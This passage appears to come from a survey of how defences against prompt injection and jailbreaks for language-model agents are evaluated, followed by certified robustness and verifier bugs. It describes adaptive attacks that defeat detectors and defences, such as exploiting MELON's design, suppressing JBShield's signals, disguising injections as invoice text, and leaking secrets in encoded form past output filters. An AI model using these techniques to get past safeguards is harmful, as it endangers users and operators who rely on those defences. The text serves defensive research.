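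Their argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. An attacker who injects a prompt usually wants a specific action, such as sending an email to a particular address, and a program can check whether the agent did it. This makes controlled comparisons of defences easier to run on agents.

### When another model judges success

Evaluators of jailbreaks often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Many of these judges label any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if its content is harmless. People also find the task difficult, because someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

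A judge's mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. A judge that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will report about 30 successes, and two thirds of them will be false.

A judge can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If a developer filters a model's output with a classifier that resembles the judge, the filter blocks the replies that the judge would flag and lets through the harmful ones that the judge would miss. The measured attack success rate will then be near zero, however many harmful replies get past the filter.

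Automated attacks make it harder to judge success, because they optimise the score rather than the attacker's real aim. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, one version of the test let their attack program choose the phrase it had to make the model print. The program chose a long string repeated many times, which models tend to copy anyway, so its high score showed nothing about StruQ. The team therefore checked all of its successful attacks by hand.

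Checks written in code are more dependable, but they can still fail. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks in a simulated environment and code checks whether it carried out a planted instruction. The automatic check failed in some cases, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appears in the proceedings of the USENIX Security conference for 2026, attacked twelve published defences:

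- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the data. RPO adds wording that its developers optimised to prevent harmful replies.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that scan text for attacks.
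- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

In every attack, the attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways and chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence.

The gradient method was GCG, which they used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning method, a language model wrote an attack, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per case, training adjusted the attacking model towards the attacks that scored best. This model was also given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The search method kept a pool of past attempts, from which a language model wrote eight new ones at a time, while another model rated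 their progress from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per case. The fourth method was a public contest for human attackers.

An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it broke StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attack tried to make the model do a different task from the one the user had set, such as detecting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. It did this with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

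Early attempts in the attack on Data Sentinel all scored badly, and progress came suddenly once a few attempts had partly worked. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before that point and reported that the defence had survived an adaptive attack.

### Static and adaptive results on the same systems

For the defences tested on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues give results for four underlying models. One of these is MetaSecAlign itself, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions. Each cell shows the attack success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, then that of the search, in per cent:

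| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
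| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the static attack and 96% with the search. Adding Spotlighting lowered the static rate to 1%, but the search then succeeded in 99% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly changed even the static rate.

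The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to the model would get a perfect score on this static test, even one that did nothing. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make models no more robust. The drop in attack success rate from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini doesn't quite fit that conclusion. With 80 test cases, the drop is too large to be sampling error alone. But they also report that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and they expect a larger budget to give a high success rate on this model too. One run per configuration isn't enough to tell whether Spotlighting helps here.

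### MELON and the value of knowing the defence

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a request to summarise the data in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the data, so MELON flags it.

On Llama 3.3, the static attack succeeded in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% without any information about MELON, by chance finding injections that worked only in the normal run. With MELON's paper and code, the attacker found this weakness deliberately and succeeded in 95% of cases, using the same kind of search and the same model.

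By Kerckhoffs's principle, 95% is the figure to use. The exact wording of MELON's second request is secret and easy for a developer to change, but new wording probably wouldn't stop the stronger attack, which relies on MELON's design.

### JBShield and a developer's own adaptive test

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker only if they use that knowledge well. JBShield, a defence against jailbreaks, checks a model's internal activations for two signals, one indicating a harmful request and the other a known style of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both signals are strong enough.

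Its developers had tried an adaptive attack, a version of GCG that also tried to alter the two signals, and reported a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that the original paper doesn't describe this attack in detail, and they could find no public code for it. They built their own in stages:

| What the attack targets | Highest success rate against the detector |
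|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 6.1% |
| JBShield's signals | 50.0% |
| The tendency to refuse and the harmful-request signal | 53.4% |

In the final attack, the jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold on every prompt. The attack still evaded detection because JBShield requires both signals and the other one had been suppressed. A fuller version of JBShield also adjusts the model's activations when it detects a signal, and the attack succeeded against this version up to 30.7% of the time.

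The advantage of the final attack over the attack on the signals alone is less clear than it looks in the table. Derya and Sunar calculate success only over the prompts for which the search produced a candidate, which were 94 of 100 in the second row and 88 of 100 in the third. Each rate comes to 47 successes out of 100 harmful requests, so either attack is enough to refute the 0%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares refusal-related activity, across several layers and word positions, with the pattern for ordinary prompts. Their best attack with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but it comes from the defence's own developers, as JBShield's 0% did, and outsiders may find a better attack.

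### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues organised a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Each of the 40 challenges had an agent, a user's task and an action that the attacker wanted the agent to take. Participants wrote text to plant in the data, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their attempts. They beat every challenge, though they didn't know whether a defence was in place.

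The search and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

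The contest shows that the program missed weaknesses in nearly a third of the scenarios, but not that a typical person beats it. The collective result matters more to a defender, because a public system also faces many attackers and only one of them has to succeed.

The contest also shows that a success rate per submission can be misleading. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and the number who did so could differ between challenges.

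### PIGuard at 0%, 28% and 71%

*AutoDojo* tests the same kind of defence against a much weaker adaptive attacker with no inside information. The attacker knows the general types of defence but not which one is running, and learns only how many times each injection worked. In each of only six rounds, a language model studies the previous attempts, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes one new injection. Each injection has to work for several different user requests, because a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask.

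These are the attack success rates on 389 cases from AgentDojo, with and without PIGuard, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it, all in per cent:

| Agent's model | Static, no defence | Static, PIGuard | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, PIGuard | Tasks completed, without → with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 | 0.0 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 66.7 → 43.9 |
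| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 77.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 4.6 | 63.2 → 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 89.5 → 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 70.2 → 47.4 |

PIGuard stopped every static attack on all five models, but it let some adaptive attacks through on each of them. The highest rate, 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison:

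- Their success rates against PIGuard come from different agent models.
- AutoDojo includes banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues left out as less realistic. On GPT-4o-mini, banking accounts for 81 of the 109 successful attacks. On the two groups of tasks that both studies used, PIGuard let through 28 of 245 attacks, or 11.4%.
- Nasr and colleagues gave their search PIGuard's confidence scores and up to 800 queries for each case.
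- They counted a case as broken if any of those queries succeeded, while AutoDojo measures how often one final injection works across different requests.

The extra information may not explain much of the gap. When AutoDojo gave its attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model writing the injections concentrated on getting past the filter, and its injections were less effective at changing what the agent did. Doubling the rounds from six to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%.

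The success rate of adaptive attacks against PIGuard depended on the model, the tasks and the attacker's resources, so neither 28% nor 71% is the single correct figure. Both studies still found that the static test understated the risk. It gave success rates of 0% or 1% on AgentDojo with every model, but in every case, some adaptive attacks got through.

An adaptive attack can also be weaker than a static one. AutoDojo compares its own attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, all limited to the same small budget. Against DataFilter, a language model that removes planted instructions from text, the best of the four earlier attacks succeeded in 5.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 12.6% for the static attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo's. A developer who had run only the earlier adaptive attacks could truthfully have reported a low success rate under adaptive attack.

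AutoDojo's attack also sometimes does worse than the static one, as it did on undefended GPT-4o-mini. This is partly because the benchmark doesn't let it reuse any of the texts it started from. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so here too an evaluator should take the best attack for each case.

### Attackers that learn between attempts

When an attacker tries many times, some of the extra successes may come from luck and some from learning. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separate the two in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as getting an agent to reveal a password or approve an unsuitable supplier. In each, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacking model sees its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model starts each round afresh.

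Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. If only the first round counted, attacks would have succeeded 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% of the time against the three models. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for ICML 2026 gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. In three of the scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and none of 36 when it couldn't. The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

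Jain and colleagues also show why a list of old attacks makes a poor test. They replayed the messages from 62 successful contests three times against each model. The messages worked 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two. A developer who tests a new model with attacks collected from other models could therefore get a low success rate even if the new model is just as easy to attack.

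How often attacks transferred also depended on the direction. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

The models also changed places depending on the threat. Jain and colleagues repeated the two scenarios with the largest gaps, using 60 new contests for each model. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

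| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to reveal a secret from its session | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Getting the model to accept a forged change to a paper's review scores | 0 | 1 | 26 |

Opus was the easiest of the three to attack in the first scenario, and Gemini was the easiest in the second. The overall rates don't show this, and they make Opus look slightly safer than GPT-5.4, although that difference could be due to chance.

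A defence can also stop one attack and not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task description over later additions that contradict it. Successful forgeries of review scores fell from 13 of 45 contests to none, but the secret still leaked in 18 of 45, the same number as without the paragraph. The paragraph addresses false claims of authority, and nothing in it would stop a model from revealing a password while explaining something else.

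Robustness also depends on the code and instructions around a model and on what the model remembers. In an open competition on one model, gpt-oss-20b, attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between participants' defensive set-ups. In another test with three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started each round afresh, but in only 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. A chatbot that keeps one long conversation may therefore be harder to attack than the main results suggest, unless the attacker can open a new session.

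### What held up better, and what detectors are good for

Defences that restrict an agent's actions by design did best in AutoDojo. Attacks on one of them, CaMeL, succeeded in at most 1.8% of AgentDojo cases. Nasr and colleagues had excluded such defences because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

The choice of model often mattered more than the added defence. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, but in 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. This supports the view that newer models are harder to attack. However, AutoDojo's attacker gets few attempts, and the two versions of Shade showed how far a low rate can rise with a better-trained attacker.

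Among the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, PIGuard was the hardest to get past, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate text. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. PromptGuard lowered task completion by only two points, but the search still succeeded in 94% of cases. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stronger detectors would keep their advantage if developers adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

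Detectors make attacks take more effort. When the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries to find a working injection without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. Detectors are also easy to install because they don't require changes to the model, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Anthropic's extra filters for Claude Opus 5 stopped most of the stronger Shade's attacks, though nearly one attempt in five still worked.

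Defences such as PIGuard are least useful when an attack doesn't look like an instruction. In one AutoDojo test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had altered the payment details in the bill's file. PIGuard removed most of the static version of the attack, which addressed the agent directly. The adaptive version read like part of an ordinary invoice, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

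Attacks seem to succeed more often as users leave more to the agent. AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 31.1% where the agent had to look up details such as the amount or the recipient. The success rate was 54.2% where the user left even the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. That last figure comes from only 24 cases built on four user requests, and one group of tasks in a second benchmark did not show this pattern.

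*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing prompt-injection defences, describes an even harder case, in which the attacker's aim matches the user's task. If a user asks a question about a document, an attacker who wants a false answer can write it into the document. The text then contains no instruction to detect, and the agent does what the user asked. To stop this, a defence would have to work out which information is true.

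## Guarantees against every attack in a stated set

A robustness figure measured by running attacks can fall when somebody finds a better attack. A proof that no image in a perturbation set changes a classifier's answer removes that risk, because every attack confined to that set must fail, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The proof guarantees nothing about images outside the chosen set.

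Certified robustness is a proof of this kind for one input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For the same model and perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Better attacks lower the right-hand figure and better proofs raise the left-hand one.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a certifiably robust classifier out of any ordinary classifier f:

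1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Let f label each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. The majority answer stays the same under every ℓ2 change smaller than

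R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is short when there are only two labels. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it gives label A to 90% of the original cloud. Among classifiers that do this, the one that gives A to the smallest share of the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with 90% of the original cloud on A's side. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture. After a move of 0.5, 61% of the cloud is still on A's side, and after a move of 0.64, exactly half is. Because this is the worst case, A keeps its majority under any move smaller than 0.64.

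The proof assumes nothing about the inside of f, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone can't justify a guarantee for any change larger than R, because the flat boundary might be the real one.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues have the network label 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use the results to calculate a lower bound on p_A. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only slightly, to 0.63. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card.

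Everyday predictions can use far fewer copies, but then the classifier sometimes abstains because the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. An attacker can exploit this to cause abstentions by making a change just inside the certified radius, which can't change the ideal majority but can bring the vote near a tie. The certificate rules out a different majority answer but doesn't guarantee that the system will answer.

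These are the results on ImageNet with the best noise level for each radius, in per cent:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls even when nobody attacks.

### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees under other measures

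An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by c makes an ℓ2 change of c × √3,072, or about 55.4c. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.64/55.4 ≈ 0.0116, or about 2.9/255, well below the usual test budget of 8/255.

An ℓ∞ change of the full 8/255 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies are too few to certify it, since even complete agreement supports a radius of only about 0.95.

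A given ℓ2 radius converts to a smaller ℓ∞ radius in larger pictures. At 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against every ℓ∞ change of up to only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Yet the same certificate covers changing a single value by half the full brightness range. The 49% in the table is therefore a real guarantee against concentrated changes, but hardly any against faint changes spread across the whole picture.

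Other kinds of noise suit other measures of the size of a change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ1 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At a radius of 3, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. But the method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need. Unless the approximation's error is bounded, the new figures are not proven in the same sense.

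### Verifying a network directly

Programs called verifiers try to prove robustness from a network's parameters. They start with the range that each input value may take and compute, layer by layer, the possible range of each neuron's output. The proof succeeds if the true label's score stays above every other score.

The ranges a verifier computes for neuron outputs are often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for −x. The true label leads by 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output can reach 1, so a verifier that treats them separately gets a worst lead of −0.5 and can't certify the input. But the neurons are never both active. If the verifier splits the problem into x below zero and x above zero, the worst lead in each half is 0.5, and the proof succeeds. This method, called branch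 and bound, can in principle settle any case, but the number of pieces can grow enormously.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for state-of-the-art certified classifiers. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The figures are percentages, and "undecided" means that the time ran out:

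| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Network | No attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

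At 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, while the other network's is at most 72.6%. The wide network appears less robust in the table, possibly only because it is harder to verify.

At 8/255, a guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench's leading network scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, which is higher than the best certified network scores with no attack at all. The 73.71% is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified network's 35.49% is a lower bound, so a better attack could in theory reverse the comparison, but it would have to find adversarial examples for more than half of the pictures that survived AutoAttack. The uncertified network looks like the better choice for most purposes, and the certified one makes sense where a user needs to know that particular answers are safe from changes of this size.

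### Errors in the verifiers

A robustness proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has an error. Developers used to check verifiers mainly against each other, which doesn't help when one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong label at chosen points and the right label almost everywhere else nearby. They kept only the points that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier claims to prove robustness over a region that contains one of these points, its proof is false.

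Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, produced false proofs. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned "verified" for all nine inputs in one of their two modes. Both relied on a software library whose calculations were valid only if a pooling layer's windows did not overlap. The windows in this network did overlap, and the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Verifiers that share a library can therefore agree on a wrong result because of a single bug, just as several attacks can all fail because of one broken gradient. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's false proofs may come from its interaction with an outside solver, but the cause is unknown.

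The competition has since adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every instance in the benchmark that year had a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably meant a bug. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect. Those eight include tools that reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so the figure isn't a count of false proofs. The winner had one answer marked as incorrect, on SoundnessBench, and the tools in second and third place had none.

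A subtler problem is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by a tiny margin, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues say that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. They want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

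### Certificates for the wrong label

An attacker can also leave the certified set. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes large changes people barely notice, such as smooth shifts in brightness. The attack penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, strong overall colour changes and differences between the colour channels, but sets no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. Against a smoothed classifier, it searches for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, so the classifier gives that label with a large certified radius. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook.

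On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the mislabelled pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. The attacked pictures also had larger radii at the three other noise levels. On ImageNet, natural pictures had clearly larger radii at two of the three noise levels (0.61 against 0.38 at σ = 0.5), but the attack tried only ten target classes there. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with ℓ∞ certificates at 8/255. On average, about 33% of the attacked pictures got a wrong label with a certificate, while 28% to 29% of natural pictures got the right label with one.

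All of these certificates are true. A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input picture won't change the classifier's output. It doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, or that nobody made a large change to the picture before the classifier received it. Certified accuracy avoids this confusion because it counts only test pictures with known labels. A deployed system has no such labels, so its operator shouldn't treat a large radius as evidence that a picture is genuine.

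The set matters just as much for text. The competition's safeNLP benchmark concerns small classifiers that could screen messages for a chatbot. Its developers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and drew a box around those numbers. A verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. In 2026 the two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof covers the rewordings inside the box, but an attacker can write a rewording that falls outside it. The verifier also doesn't check the language model that produces the numbers.

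### CaMeL

Developers can get guarantees for agents without proving anything about the language model. They assume the model may output anything and use ordinary software to limit what its output can do.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, works roughly as follows. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes from Monday's meeting to Dana. A language model that is given only this request writes a short program to find the notes, look up Dana's address and send the email. If the task requires extracting information from untrusted text, a second model without access to tools does it. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a policy. An instruction hidden in the notes can't forward the user's inbox, because no line of the program does so and reading the notes can't add one. If the address came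 from an untrusted document, its label would show this, and the interpreter could block the email or ask the user.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the system as a whole. A sandbox that permits email also permits an email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each call came from.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program or cause a tool call that the policy forbids. This holds whatever the models output, as long as four assumptions are true:

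- The user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes in an attacker's text breaks this assumption.
- The labels record the true source of each value.
- The policy forbids the calls that would do harm.
- The interpreter has no exploitable flaws. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features such as exceptions make strong guarantees about the flow of information difficult. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

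*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results that CaMeL's developers reported. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. No injection succeeded within its threat model, although AutoDojo's attacks later succeeded in up to 1.8% of cases.

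Several harms remain possible even if every assumption holds. CaMeL doesn't try to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, because the summary is text and involves no forbidden action. Information can also leak through allowed calls. For example, a program might read a private number and then visit a website the attacker runs. If the attacker can make the program crash before the visit whenever the number has a certain value, they can learn something about the number from whether the visit happens. CaMeL's developers demonstrated one leak through exceptions and another through indirect dependencies.

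Tasks whose outcome has to depend on untrusted text are harder still. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a request to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email proposes one. The current approach is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

### Progent and its adaptive test

*Progent* (2025) presents a lighter tool that developers can add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against a list of rules, such as one that lets the agent read files but send money only to a named recipient. It blocks any call the rules forbid, however persuasive the injected text is.

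Developers can write Progent's rules by hand or have a language model write them for each request. The model can also update the rules after a tool returns results, which weakens the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in those results may lead the model to loosen the rules. The paper also notes that hand-written rules are error-prone and that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's text output. Progent also doesn't track where the data in a tool call came from, so permission to email a colleague covers an email whose contents an attacker supplied.

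Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the rule updates. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the model would add it to the permitted actions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. The table gives means over three runs on part of AgentDojo, in per cent:

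| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence → Progent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 → 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 → 19.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 → 27.1 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 → 25.8 |

Progent clearly helped against the static attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the adaptive attack had a lower mean success rate than the static one, so it was not the best attack available. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have shown how much of the low rate was due to the wording and how much to Progent. Taking the more successful attack for each group of tasks gives a mean of 4.8%, but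 this figure is lowered by the workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded with or without a defence.

Results varied little across the three runs, but each run used the same eight user tasks per group, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. The attack was a single hand-written template. It did not use automated search or try to do harm using only permitted calls. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same principle, call the result preliminary. It is consistent with adaptive tests on GPT-4o by Progent's developers, where attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%, and with AutoDojo, where Progent was the defence that remained effective. In this set-up, the defence also cut the share of completed tasks by more than half on Slack and workspace tasks, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

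### Output filtering

An output filter is simpler than either system. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting its most successful attempts and trying new strategies. Five defences that relied on instructions to the model or screening of the input all failed, after between 39 and 277 rounds. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing, alone or combined with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000.

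The zero is less informative than the number of attacks suggests. Like the filter, the scoring program looked for exact text from the hidden instructions, so a reply that got past the filter would almost certainly score as harmless. If the chatbot had spelled the token letter by letter or encoded it, both programs would have missed it. Nothing steered the search towards such replies either, because it kept the attempts with the highest scores. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded and reworded leaks escape both programs. They also tested only single messages, not conversations, and their company sells security testing.

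If its code is correct, the filter guarantees that no reply contains the listed text in its original form, and this can be established without testing any attacks. That is useful against accidental disclosure and careless attackers, but someone who wants the token can use the information in any form. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping credentials out of the model's instructions and in a separate service that the agent can call. A model can't reveal, in any encoding, a token that it has never received. An attacker might still persuade the agent to use the service, so the developer would also need rules about which calls to allow.

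## Choosing a threat model and reporting the result

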